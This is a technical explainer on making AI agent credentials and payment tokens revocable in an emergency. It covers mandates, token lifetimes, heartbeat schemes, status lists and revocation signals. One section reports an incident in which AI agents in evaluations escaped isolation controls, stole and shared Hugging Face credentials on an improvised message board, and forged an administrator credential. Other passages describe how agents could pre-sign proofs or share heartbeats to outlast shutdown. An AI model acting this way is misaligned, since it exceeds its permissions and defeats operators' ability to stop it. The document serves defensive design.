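# Designing AI agent credentials and payment tokens for emergency revocation

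## What credentials an AI agent holds and what revoking them means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or an organisation, such as calling online services or buying things. To do this, it presents credentials, which are digital objects that prove who it is or what it may do. The credential issuer creates or signs a credential, and the verifier, which is a service, merchant or payment network, decides whether to accept it. Emergency revocation means withdrawing an agent's credentials quickly, so that verifiers refuse the agent even if it keeps trying to act. It may apply to one agent that has gone wrong or to every agent that runs on one model or platform.

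Shopping agents' credentials are hard to revoke because one purchase uses credentials from several issuers, and usually no single party can withdraw them all. In an invented example that uses real kinds of credential, a platform runs 100,000 shopping agents for users in several countries. Each agent holds three credentials: an access token, which lets the agent use a service within stated limits; a card token, which replaces the user's card number and works only in a defined setting; and a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable statement of what the user has authorised the agent to buy, with a cap of $200 a day. The agents identify themselves to merchants with cryptographic keys that the platform has registered with a card network.

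### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

A user tells her agent to buy a certain pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and goes to bed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses nearly the same example for a purchase made in the user's absence. AP2 is an open protocol for agent payments that Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

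Two credentials are in place before she says anything. She has connected the agent to a credential provider, AP2's term for the party, such as a digital wallet, that supplies her payment methods. AP2 leaves the form of that connection fairly open, but the likely choice is OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes OAuth consent as the primary way for consumers to delegate authority to an agent. Once she consents, the wallet issues the agent an access token.

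The other is the identity key. The platform registers the agent with a card network, which lists the public half of the key in a directory, and the platform keeps the private half for signing. Lohe and Allen describe this arrangement for Visa and Mastercard, each with its own directory, in *Securing agentic commerce*. They write for Cloudflare, a company that screens web traffic for merchants.

The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants, and she confirms with a fingerprint or something similar. She does this on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on deterministic code without a language model. The result is a signed mandate (strictly, a linked pair, one covering the goods and one covering the payment). It sets out the conditions a purchase must meet and includes the agent's public key, so that the agent can later sign for a specific purchase under it. It also has an end date.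 AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the protocol's core specification, recommends the earliest date that still lets the agent finish the task.

The price drops during the night. The agent visits the shop's website and signs its requests with the identity key. The merchant, or Cloudflare acting for it, finds the public key and checks that the signature has not expired and that its one-time number has not been used before. It also checks whether the agent has marked the visit as browsing or paying, then verifies the signature itself. In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the signature is valid for one hour.

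The merchant sends back a signed description of the cart. The agent signs a final version of the mandate and ties it to that cart with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anything in the cart changes. The agent then sends the access token and the payment half of the mandate to the wallet. The wallet checks the purchase against the user's conditions, as does the card network if it takes part, and the wallet then releases the card token. The token service provider, usually the card network, created this token and keeps the link to the real card number. The agent gives the card token and the goods half of the mandate to the merchant, whose payment processor must check that the payment credential is valid for this cart.

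From here on the purchase uses the ordinary card system, which has five main parties: the cardholder, the merchant, the merchant's bank (the acquirer), the card network and the cardholder's bank (the issuer). The acquirer sends a payment request across the network, which replaces the card token with the real card number, and the issuer approves or declines the request, normally within seconds. The merchant later submits the approved payment and the banks settle with one another, often a day or more after the approval. Withdrawing the card token in that interval blocks the next purchase but generally doesn't stop the approved payment for the shoes.

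| Credential | Who issues it | Who verifies it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity key | The platform creates it; the card network lists the public half | The merchant, or a company such as Cloudflare for the merchant | The card network, by removing the listing; the platform, by retiring the key |
| Access token | The wallet | The wallet | The wallet, on its own decision or at the request of the user or platform |
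| Card token | The token service provider | The card network and the card issuer | The token service provider or the card issuer |
| Mandate | The user, by signing on a trusted surface | The merchant for the goods; the wallet, network and payment processor for the payment | AP2's core specification describes no withdrawal step; the mandate ends at its expiry date |

The platform will probably be the first to notice that its agents are misbehaving, but the only credential in the table that it controls directly is its own key. It has to ask someone else to revoke the access tokens and card tokens. The mandate stays valid until its end date, even if the user who signed it changes her mind. Under the core specification, her practical remedy is to get one of the other credentials withdrawn.

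### Expiry, suspension, revocation and removal

Expiry is the simplest way for a credential to end, because the issuer writes in an end date and a verifier needs only a clock to enforce it. But South notes that long-running tasks may outlive the first access token, so systems need a secure way to refresh it. Expiry therefore stops an agent only if the agent can no longer refresh its token.

Revocation permanently withdraws a credential before its stated end. Suspension is temporary, and whoever imposed it can lift it without issuing a new credential. If the hypothetical platform suspends all 100,000 agents on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, users lose some hours of shopping. If it has their credentials revoked instead, it needs 100,000 new sets, and many users will have to repeat consent and signing.

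In both cases, the credential itself does not change. A revoked mandate still has a valid signature and an end date in the future, so a verifier that checks only those two things will accept it. Revocation therefore works only as well as the channel used to notify verifiers, and much of the engineering goes into that channel.

Removing the agent's registered identity leaves its other credentials in place. Once the key is gone from the card network's directory, a merchant that looks for it there can no longer confirm who is calling. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an overview of its scheme for recognising approved agents, assigns this check to the merchant, and a merchant that skips it will sell as before. The wallet relies on its own access token and may never consult the directory. AP2's core specification does not tie the key named in a mandate to the key in a card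 network's directory, so the mandate could also survive the removal.

### Why stopping the agent is not enough

In most emergencies, the platform should kill the agent's process, which it can do immediately and on its own. But this does not revoke the agent's credentials. A credential is data, and a verifier cannot detect whether the process that first received it is still running. Many access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, so a copy in a log file or in another agent's memory is as valid as the original.

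Some credentials are less useful to a thief who copies them. Each web request the agent signs contains a one-time number, so a thief who captures a request gains little because it will fail if sent again. A stolen mandate is of little use without the private key that matches the public key it names. Both protections fail if the thief also gets the private key.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the actor choosing an action and the runtime holding the credentials may be distinct entities. If the platform shuts down only the model, the runtime may still have queued work and the means to carry it out. Zhou and Zhang (2026) list several ways this goes wrong in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. A message can sit in a queue after someone has withdrawn approval for it, a retry can repeat an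 operation whose first outcome is unknown, and an agent that received part of a task from another agent can carry on after the first one has changed its plan. For example, a platform could stop a shopping agent at noon, and a helper agent it had sent to look for concert tickets could still buy some at one o'clock.

The remedy for delegated credentials is a cascade, which revokes a credential and every credential derived from it. A cascade depends on a record of who passed authority to whom, but AP2 leaves delegation between shopping agents outside its current scope. Even with a good record, how far a cascade should reach is debatable. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that preserves access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent chain of authority to it remains valid. That rule is sensible when one of an agent's ten users withdraws, but wrong when the agent itself is the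 reason for the revocation.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using credentials that outlived the runs that found them. The incident involved access to computer systems, not payments. OpenAI reports that the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It posted them to a message board the agents had improvised on an internal software server, where agents in later evaluations could pick them up. The next day, agents extracted a credential for Hugging Face's production systems and shared it the same way, and a separate evaluation run later reused it. Ending the run that found a credential would not have disabled the copy on the board.

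Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, the company said that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about credentials it had found among its agents' stored files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

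According to OpenAI's report, on July 19 agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier activity had left in a cache on OpenAI's own software server. They used it to create a new administrator credential, which the server accepted. Revoking credentials one at a time does not stop someone who can make more, so an emergency plan also has to cover the credential issuer's signing keys.

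### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the decision to withdraw a credential until no verifier accepts it. If t₀ is the moment of decision and tᵥ the moment at which verifier v begins to refuse, then

W = max(tᵥ) − t₀, taken over all verifiers v.

The slowest merchant determines the revocation window. If 999 merchants refuse an agent within a minute and one keeps accepting it for six hours, the window is six hours, because an agent looking for a way to pay has that long to find that merchant.

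Several delays add up inside the window: the order has to reach the credential issuer, the issuer has to act on it, and the verifiers have to find out. In the procedure that Lohe and Allen describe, Cloudflare, as the verifier, fetches an agent's public key from the directory only if it has not already stored a copy. Removing the key from the directory would therefore seem to have no effect at Cloudflare until the stored copy expires or somebody clears it. Lohe and Allen do not say how long the copy lasts.

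The revocation window starts at the decision to revoke, so it excludes the time spent detecting the problem. Faster revocation would not have helped during the days in July before anyone at OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion.

On the invented platform, the mandates allow agents to spend at most 100,000 × $200, or $20 million, a day. If the agents spend that amount steadily, each hour of exposure costs about $833,000. But a daily cap doesn't limit how fast agents spend, so a fault that makes every agent spend at once could use up the whole $20 million in the first few minutes. A one-hour window would then cost as much as a twelve-hour one. If the window runs past the time when the caps reset, the maximum loss rises to $40 million. Shortening the window therefore helps mainly with slow losses, and the platform depends on the size of the cap to limit fast ones.

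## Choosing how long a credential lasts

The simplest way to shorten the exposure window is to issue credentials that expire soon and have the agent renew them repeatedly. Shortly before an access token expires, the agent sends the credential issuer a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that only the issuer accepts, and gets a new access token. To shut the agent down, the issuer refuses the next renewal. The verifiers don't need to be notified, because they already check the expiry date. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes this for AI agents, with five-minute access tokens as its example, and notes that the renewals slow transactions down.

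The issuer will still renew a misbehaving agent's credential unless someone reports a problem. In the shoe purchase, the wallet issues the access token, so the platform would have to contact the wallet. The platform can avoid this by keeping the refresh tokens in its own service and giving the agents only the access tokens. It can then stop the renewals itself, even if nobody at the wallet responds.

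Expiry doesn't cancel what the agent obtained while its access token was valid. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), the agent may have used the token to create another one, start a long-running job, or approve the first half of a two-step operation whose second half never checks the token again. A shopping agent has this problem at every purchase, because the wallet releases a card token in exchange for a valid access token, and the card token can keep working after the access token expires. Giving the access token a five-minute lifetime limits the agent's access to the wallet, but the card token needs its own limit.

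### Typical lifetimes

OAuth access tokens usually last 15 to 60 minutes, according to *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026). Companies that run many programs on their own servers often use a different standard, SPIFFE, which gives each running program (a "workload") an identity it can prove. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists the default lifetimes in SPIRE, software that issues these identities. A workload certificate lasts one hour, and a JSON Web Token, a compact signed message that serves the same purpose, lasts five minutes. The key that signs them lasts 24 hours, and someone who steals it could sign new credentials until it expires.

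SPIRE issues credentials from a registration entry for each workload. An operator can set an end date on the entry, but SPIFFE warns that this is a data management feature and not a security feature, so it is not a dependable way to schedule a shutdown.

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) finds that A2A, a protocol through which agents send each other work, does not enforce expiry on its OAuth-style access tokens. Another such protocol, ACP, recommends short lifetimes but leaves enforcement optional. In the paper's example, an attacker who intercepts a travel-booking agent's access token on public Wi-Fi could change the user's flights days after the session ended. Without enforced expiry, an operator can't shut down an agent by refusing to renew its token, because the agent never needs to renew it.

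### Five minutes or an hour

Suppose one wallet serves all 100,000 agents on the invented platform. If each access token lasts L seconds and agents renew just before expiry, the wallet handles 100,000 ÷ L renewals a second. After the wallet stops renewing tokens, an agent can keep its access for at most L seconds.

| Lifetime | Renewals per second | Worst exposure | Loss if agents spend steadily | Loss if every agent spends at once |
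|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 333 | 5 minutes | up to $69,000 | $20 million |
| 1 hour | 28 | 60 minutes | up to $833,000 | $20 million |

The steady losses are calculated as if every agent keeps spending until the window closes. In practice the access tokens expire at different times, so the loss would be about half as large.

The load of 333 renewals a second is below SPIRE's default limit of 500 signing requests a second of each type from a single IP address. Renewing early is safer, but if the agents renewed halfway through each lifetime, the rate would double to 667, which is over that limit if all the requests reach the server through one address. Reliability also suffers, because a wallet outage longer than five minutes stops every agent, including the well-behaved ones.

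The shorter lifetime does not reduce the loss from a fast fault. Each agent can spend up to $200 a day, so one $200 purchase per agent spends the whole $20 million, and five minutes is enough time for that. Only a spending limit caps how much an agent can lose while its credential is valid. The platform could lower the daily cap, or ask the wallet to release no more than, for example, $1 million an hour across all its agents. The hourly limit would reduce the loss from a fast fault to $1 million within any one hour, but it would also turn away honest shoppers during a busy sale.

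When a fault is slow, such as agents buying the wrong size of shoe, the five-minute design prevents more than 90 percent of the loss that would otherwise follow the decision to stop them.

### Counting uses instead of minutes

An agent can act much faster than a person, so a credential lifetime that is safe for a person may be too long for an agent. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives an upper bound of v × L on the number of unauthorised operations after revocation, where v is the agent's speed and L is the credential's lifetime. At 100 operations a second, a 60-second credential allows up to 6,000 unauthorised operations.

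Parakhin's alternative, which adopts a proposal in South's paper, is a credential that expires after n uses. The agent must then return to the issuer, which refuses to renew the credential if it has been revoked. The agent can therefore perform at most n unauthorised operations per credential, however fast it works. The drawback is more frequent renewal, once every 50 operations with n = 50 and once every ten with n = 10.

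Parakhin tested the idea only in simulation. An agent performing 100 operations per time step made 6,000 unauthorised ones under a 60-step lifetime and 50 under a 50-use limit, a 120-fold reduction. Because the agent's speed was constant, both numbers follow directly from the settings, so the result adds little to the formulas. In a slower scenario, with ten agents acting at random in a payment business, the 60-use limit allowed slightly more unauthorised operations than the timed credential (32.3 against 29.9). The simulated agent keeps its own count of remaining uses. A real verifier couldn't trust a rogue agent to do that, and if the agent used several verifiers, they would have to share the count.

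A use limit suits an agent that reads thousands of customer records. It protects the shopping platform less, because one use can spend the whole daily cap. Parakhin acknowledges that, in general, a use limit restricts the number of operations but not their effect, and that a hostile agent could save its remaining uses for the most damaging ones.

### Narrow scopes

The scope of a credential is the set of actions it permits. The wallet could issue an access token that lets the agent request card tokens under one mandate, but not read the user's past purchases or change her delivery address. A narrow scope reduces the harm an agent can do during the exposure window. It doesn't shorten the window or prevent mistakes within the permitted actions, such as buying the wrong shoes.

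Scopes also tend to widen without anyone deciding that they should. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that was approved to read a calendar but later gains access to email, files or payments, with no change to its code. They recommend fresh approval whenever an agent gets a new tool. They also favour combining a permanent identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions, so the platform can replace an agent's access tokens throughout the day and still know which agent it is dealing with.

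A credential can also name the one service that may accept it, which engineers call audience restriction. The IETF, the body that sets many internet standards, recommends this in its 2025 security guidance for OAuth because an access token stolen from one service then can't be used at another. But the agent needs a separate access token for each service. If every agent on the platform used three services that relied on the same issuer, the five-minute design would need 1,000 renewals a second.

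### Binding a credential to a key

Key binding turns a bearer credential into one that works only if the agent proves, at each use, that it holds a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines one common method. The agent signs its request for an access token with its private key, and the issuer ties the token to the matching public key. For every later request, the agent signs a new proof containing the request's web address and type, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The verifier checks that the key that signed the proof matches the public key tied to the token.

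With mutual TLS, the other common method, both sides of an encrypted connection identify themselves with keys. The verifier compares the fingerprint of the agent's key with the one tied to the access token. The IETF recommends binding access tokens to a key in one of these ways where the system's design allows it.

Key binding works well against copied credentials. In July 2026, agents posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board. If those credentials had required a private key that the finder did not have, the finder could not have used them.

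Binding a credential to a key does not restrain the agent that legitimately holds the key, and in an emergency revocation that agent is usually the problem. The platform can instead keep the key in a separate signing service that lets the agent use the key but not copy it. Switching off the service then prevents the agent from getting new proofs.

Proofs made in advance are a way around this, because whoever controls the key can sign proofs with future timestamps and store them. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and takes them to another machine. An agent could do the same before a shutdown and leave the proofs with a helper. Verifiers can counter this by supplying an unpredictable value that each proof must include, and changing it often. Where verifiers don't do this, Fett and colleagues advise against long-lived access tokens. Each proof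 contains a hash of a specific access token, so nobody can prepare proofs for a token that does not exist yet, and stored proofs stop working when the current token expires.

DPoP also leaves the body of a request unsigned. An attacker who can alter messages could keep the proof and change the quantity in an order, for example. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to prevent this (Fett et al.).

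### Heartbeats from a parent agent

Short lifetimes become harder to manage when agents create other agents. Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, describes a coding assistant that launches 50 sub-agents, each with a one-hour access token. The assistant starts producing faulty code and the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep installing that code until their tokens expire. Cutting the lifetime to 40 seconds would stop them sooner, but 100,000 agents would then need 2,500 renewals a second, and each agent would need an almost unbroken connection to the issuer.

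Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials (Deochake, May 2026) replaces renewal with a signal from the parent, the agent or service that created the other agents. The parent has a private key just for this signal. When it creates a child agent, it derives the child's key and issues a credential containing a hash that ties the child to the parent's signal key. Verifiers store the matching public key in advance.

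The scheme divides time into numbered periods, ten seconds long in the recommended setting. In each period the parent signs a message of about 168 bytes, the heartbeat, which contains the period number, and sends it to its children. When a child wants to use a service, the verifier sends it a random challenge, and the child signs the challenge together with a recent heartbeat. The verifier then makes four checks:

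1. By the verifier's own clock, the heartbeat is not too old.
2. The parent's signature on the heartbeat is genuine.
3. The hash in the child's credential matches this parent.
4. The child's signature is genuine.

All four need only the stored key and a clock, so they work even if the verifier has lost its connection to everyone else. The operator can shut down all the children by stopping the parent, without having to reach the children or the verifiers.

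The exposure window has a definite limit. If A is the greatest age at which verifiers accept a heartbeat, Δ the length of a period and ε the largest clock error, then

W ≤ A + Δ + ε.

With A = 30 seconds and Δ = 10 seconds, verifiers accept heartbeats up to three periods old. Suppose the parent signs the heartbeat for period 100 and the operator stops the parent immediately afterwards. Verifiers will accept that heartbeat through period 103 and refuse it when period 104 begins, 40 seconds after the start of period 100. If the operator instead stops the parent at the end of period 100, verifiers will accept the heartbeat for only 30 more seconds. A verifier whose clock is one second slow reaches period 104 one second late, so the limit becomes 41 seconds.

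### What the heartbeat experiments found

With those settings, Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds, within the 40-second limit. In another experiment, Deochake shut down an agent in charge of five worker agents that were making continuous tool calls. The workers ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls over 11.9 seconds, then stopped. With one-hour OAuth access tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake observed, and could have continued for most of an hour, making about 14,000 calls at that rate.

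Deochake also gave one worker a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. When guardrails inside the agent software were the only defence, the worker made 20 calls after revocation. With heartbeats, all ten of its attempts failed, because the service does the check and the agent's intentions do not affect it.

The claimed 90-fold improvement over OAuth comes from comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour access token. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. The stronger case for heartbeats is that the parent signs one message per period, however many children it has, and that verifiers can enforce the shutdown offline.

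Lost heartbeats can lock out legitimate agents. In a simulation of 100 children over 100 periods, with the network losing 10% of heartbeats, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. Deochake attributes the low rate to the fact that a child must miss four heartbeats in a row before it is refused, but the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or only 0.01%. Most of the difference probably comes from the start of the run, when a child that misses its first heartbeat has no older one to use. If so, the rate would be below 0.15% for an agent that runs for hours and higher for one that runs for only a minute. The simulation also treats losses as independent. In a real outage, every heartbeat may fail at once, and the whole group would stop within 40 seconds.

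Deochake suggests letting the parent sign a few heartbeats ahead of time, which reduced the false refusals to 0.01%. But if a parent has already handed out the next three heartbeats, its children can act for up to 70 seconds after the parent stops, instead of 40.

### Weaknesses in the heartbeat scheme

The evidence comes from a preprint by a single author, Deochake, who ran the benchmarks on one Apple workstation and simulated long-distance networks. The largest test had 10,000 agents, a tenth as many as the invented platform has. Deochake acknowledges not having tested heartbeat delivery across several regions on real infrastructure.

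In one run with three levels of agents, the verifier took 8.16 seconds to refuse the lowest agent, exceeding the 8-second bound. Deochake lists the run as a pass and does not explain the excess. It may just be a measurement delay, and a later run with 49 agents on four levels took at most 16.0 seconds against a bound of 20. But the proof covers one parent and its children, and the published checking procedure checks only one parent's heartbeat. Elsewhere Deochake mentions checking signatures for every level. A verifier that skipped those checks would keep accepting the lowest agents as long as a rogue agent in the middle kept sending heartbeats.

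Withdrawing a single child looks less secure than withdrawing all of them. The parent withdraws one child by no longer sending it heartbeats. But a heartbeat is not specific to one child, so the excluded agent can use a sibling's copy, and in one of the scheme's delivery methods, agents forward heartbeats to each other. After the message board of July 2026, it would be unwise to assume that agents will not share heartbeats.

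The published procedure also rejects old heartbeats, but as written it does not reject heartbeats dated in the future. The software did reject them in Deochake's tests, so it presumably contains the missing check. Anyone building from the paper should add this check, because without it an agent could use heartbeats signed in advance for longer than intended.

To fit the scheme into OAuth, Deochake gives access tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, and relies on the heartbeat to end them sooner. A service that has not added the heartbeat check would treat the token as an ordinary one, valid for its full lifetime. On the shopping platform, a single wallet that had not upgraded would extend the 40-second window to 24 hours. Access tokens should keep their short lifetimes until every verifier checks the heartbeat.

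The scheme fails offline if someone steals the parent's signal key, because the thief can sign fresh heartbeats indefinitely, even after the operator stops the real parent. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware, which is sensible given that OpenAI's agents found signing-key material in a cache in July. If the key leaks, the operator has to tell every verifier over the network to stop trusting it, and heartbeats were supposed to make such messages unnecessary.

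## Publishing revocations through status lists, live checks and signals

An agent's credential keeps working until it expires, even if the issuer refuses to renew it. To end it sooner, the issuer has to inform the verifiers, unless they use something like heartbeats and can detect when those stop. The issuer can publish a status list for verifiers to download, answer their queries about individual credentials, or send them a message when it revokes one.

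An issuer that checks its own credentials doesn't need to publish revocations. The wallet in the shoe purchase both issues and verifies the access token, so it can look in its own records. Merchants don't have the issuer's records. If the platform gives each of its 100,000 agents a signed credential that certifies the agent's identity key, and 10,000 merchants check it before they sell, each merchant has to learn of a revocation from the platform.

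### Asking the issuer to revoke

The order to revoke often comes from someone other than the credential issuer, such as a platform that needs a wallet to act. OAuth Token Revocation (RFC 7009), a 2013 IETF standard, covers one credential at a time. The software that holds an access or refresh token sends it to the issuer, which invalidates it. Issuers must support this for refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends it for access tokens. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that, under the standard, some servers may learn of a revocation later than others. A platform that keeps its agents' refresh tokens in its own service could use RFC 7009, at one request per agent, but someone without a copy of the credential can't.

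*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a broader revocation command for emergencies. When an outside party, such as a security tool, names a user, the issuer must revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but it doesn't have to, because it can't always do so directly. Some access tokens only refer to a record at the issuer, which can invalidate them by deleting the record. Others are self-contained, and a verifier can check them without contacting the issuer, so the issuer needs another channel, such as a status list, to tell verifiers that they have been revoked.

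The issuer's success response means only that revocation has begun. The issuer may send a notice when it finishes, but doesn't have to. The proposal also fits agents poorly because each order names a user. An order against one shopping agent would log out everything else that user has connected to the wallet, and stopping all 100,000 agents would take 100,000 orders and as many fresh logins. Parecki's draft was an individual submission that the IETF never endorsed, and it expired in late August 2026. A platform and a wallet could still agree to use it.

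### Lists that verifiers download

Websites have had this problem for decades. A certificate authority vouches for a website's key by signing a certificate, and the visitor's browser is the verifier. The oldest remedy is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports about 3,000 active CRLs totaling 300 MB. A browser would have to keep downloading them all to stay current, and no browser does this. Google sends Chrome users a hand-picked selection each day, about 35,000 of four million revocations.

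Mozilla's CRLite fits all four million revocations into Firefox by encoding them in two compact filters. One flags every revoked certificate along with some good ones, and the other corrects the mistakes. Firefox downloads a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between, about 300 kB a day on average, and checks each certificate on the user's computer. Mozilla includes every revocation because about half have no stated reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. But Firefox updates its copy only every 12 hours. In that time, agents on the shopping platform could spend $10 million at a steady rate.

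Credentials for agents can use a simpler format, because the issuer can give each one a place in the list when it creates it. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, define such a format for the IETF. On the shopping platform it would work as follows:

1. The platform assigns each new credential a position in the list, and writes that position and the list's web address into the credential.
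2. It keeps one bit per credential, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. It compresses the bits, signs the result and publishes the file.
3. A merchant first checks the credential's own signature and expiry date. If they are good, it fetches the file or uses a stored copy.
4. The merchant checks the file's signature and dates, then reads the bit at the credential's position.

For 100,000 agents, the bits take up 12.5 KB (100,000 ÷ 8 bytes). With 1% of the agents revoked, the list compresses to 1.4 KB, according to Looker and colleagues. With all of them revoked, it compresses to 35 bytes, because a long run of identical bits contains almost no information, while a CRL-style list of identifiers would grow to about 1.5 MB. Neither figure includes the signature. A platform that also wants to mark agents as suspended needs two bits per credential, or 25 KB before compression.

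The IETF has approved the format, and its editors are preparing it for publication. According to the IETF's record of the draft, the format has at least six implementations, and the European Union's digital identity wallet project is waiting for it. The W3C, which sets web standards, published a similar format, the Bitstring Status List, as a standard in 2025.

### How old a list can be

Merchants store the list so that they don't have to fetch it for every sale. If a merchant keeps each copy for 15 minutes and the platform revokes an agent just after the merchant's last download, the merchant will keep accepting the agent for almost 15 minutes. If every agent has gone wrong and they spend steadily, the delay costs up to $208,000.

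The window can be twice as long if the platform publishes on a schedule. For example, if it issues a new list every 15 minutes from 12:00 and revokes an agent at 12:01, a merchant that downloads the 12:00 list at 12:14 will keep it until 12:29. The platform can avoid most of this extra delay by publishing a new list as soon as it revokes anything. Merchants can also time their next download from when the platform signed the list instead of when they downloaded it, which Looker and colleagues suggest for critical uses. For ordinary use, they recommend timing from the download because it spreads the downloads out.

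A list can contain a refresh interval, after which merchants should look for a newer copy, and an expiry date, after which they must stop relying on the old one. The expiry date matters when the network is down or an attacker blocks the download. The draft's sample list, which is only an illustration, has a refresh interval of 12 hours and an expiry date about 19 years after signing. A platform that copied those values would let a disconnected merchant accept a revoked agent until the agent's own credential expired. Deochake treats the exposure window of the W3C list as infinite when a verifier is cut off. That is too pessimistic for an IETF list, provided the issuer sets an expiry date and the merchant obeys it.

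The load depends on the number of merchants, not on how busy the agents are. If 10,000 merchants each cache the file for 15 minutes, the platform serves about 11 downloads a second (10,000 ÷ 900). Because the file is signed, the platform can have an outside company host it without trusting that company to report the statuses honestly.

### Live questions to the issuer

Token introspection, another OAuth standard, removes the wait for the next download. A service that receives an access token sends it to the issuer, which replies whether it is active. Deochake gives introspection an exposure window of 15 to 60 minutes, the usual lifetime of an access token. That window applies to a service that doesn't check the token, or that accepts it when the issuer fails to reply. A service that checks every time and rejects the token if it gets no reply has almost no exposure window.

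A live check requires the platform to answer a request every time an agent uses its credential. If each of the 100,000 agents visits 100 shops a day to compare prices, and every shop checks the agent's credential, the platform has to answer 116 requests a second, about ten times as many as with the 15-minute list. If merchants refreshed the list every minute, though, the platform would serve 167 downloads a second, so live checks would give fresher answers with fewer requests. The downloads would still be easier to serve, since each is a copy of the same file.

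Web browsers made live checks through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), asking the certificate authority whether a website's certificate had been revoked while they set up the connection. Aas (2025) reports in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, handled about 340 billion of these requests a month at the peak in early 2025, or more than 140,000 a second. Only about 15,000 a second reached its own servers. A content delivery network answered the rest from stored copies, so a "live" answer could be out of date.

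If an OCSP check got no answer, browsers generally accepted the certificate anyway. A thief with a stolen certificate who controlled the victim's network could therefore block the check and still have the certificate accepted. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025) concludes that browsers either didn't check OCSP or checked it in a way that gave no security benefit. Speed was one reason browsers didn't require an answer. Goodwin of Mozilla explained in eWeek's *Firefox 37 Feature to Improve SSL/TLS Certificate Security* that a typical website involves two to four certificates, and that waiting for OCSP on each would noticeably slow page loading. Mozilla later measured the median delay at 100 milliseconds per request.

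Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, and now publishes revocations only through CRLs. Aas says the main reason was privacy, because an OCSP request shows the certificate authority which website a visitor at a particular internet address is opening. Aas also cites simplicity, since the OCSP service had taken considerable resources to run every year and CRLs made it unnecessary.

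This history counts less against live checks for payments than against live checks in browsers. A browser that requires an answer delays or blocks a page the user wants to see now. A card payment already waits for a live answer from the card issuer, so another 100 milliseconds hardly matters, especially when an agent is buying while the shopper is asleep. Privacy is a harder problem for live payment checks than delay.

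### Messages sent to verifiers

With the Shared Signals Framework, the issuer notifies each verifier through a stream the verifier has set up in advance. When the issuer revokes something, it signs a short message about the event and either pushes it to the verifier or holds it until the verifier next asks. The verifier checks the signature, acknowledges the message and acts on it. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, such as the end of a session. It covers "human or robotic users", so it can include agents.

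A pushed message can arrive almost immediately, and pushing creates almost no traffic on days with few revocations. But if the platform sends each merchant a separate event for each agent, revoking 100,000 agents across 10,000 merchants takes a billion messages. The status list would record the same revocations in one small file.

A merchant that receives no messages can't tell whether every agent is still in good standing or the stream has broken. If the issuer relies on push alone, revoked agents keep working during an outage, even if the issuer queues the messages and sends them later. The verifier therefore needs regular test messages or a second source of revocation status. An acknowledgement doesn't prove that a revocation is being enforced, since Liu and colleagues found that a system can store a revocation without enforcing it. The best use of push on the shopping platform would be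 to send each merchant a single message when a new status list is available. Merchants that get the message fetch the list at once, and those that miss it find out at their next scheduled download.

The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced the approval of both final specifications on September 16, 2025. OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that implementers first tested their products against the final versions in October. A profile meant to make different companies' products work together is not yet final. OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that on September 15, 2026, the working group agreed to change the profile and restart the review. The new review takes 75 days, so the profile is unlikely to be final before December. Until then, a platform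 should test its signals with each large merchant separately.

### When the check fails

A verifier that can't determine a credential's status has to either accept the credential (failing open), as browsers did with OCSP, or refuse it (failing closed). Looker and colleagues recommend, but don't require, refusing the credential if any step of the status check fails.

The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the credential has been revoked, given that the check failed. Let L be the loss from accepting a revoked credential and B the cost of turning away a good one. Refusing is cheaper on average when

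p × L > (1 − p) × B.

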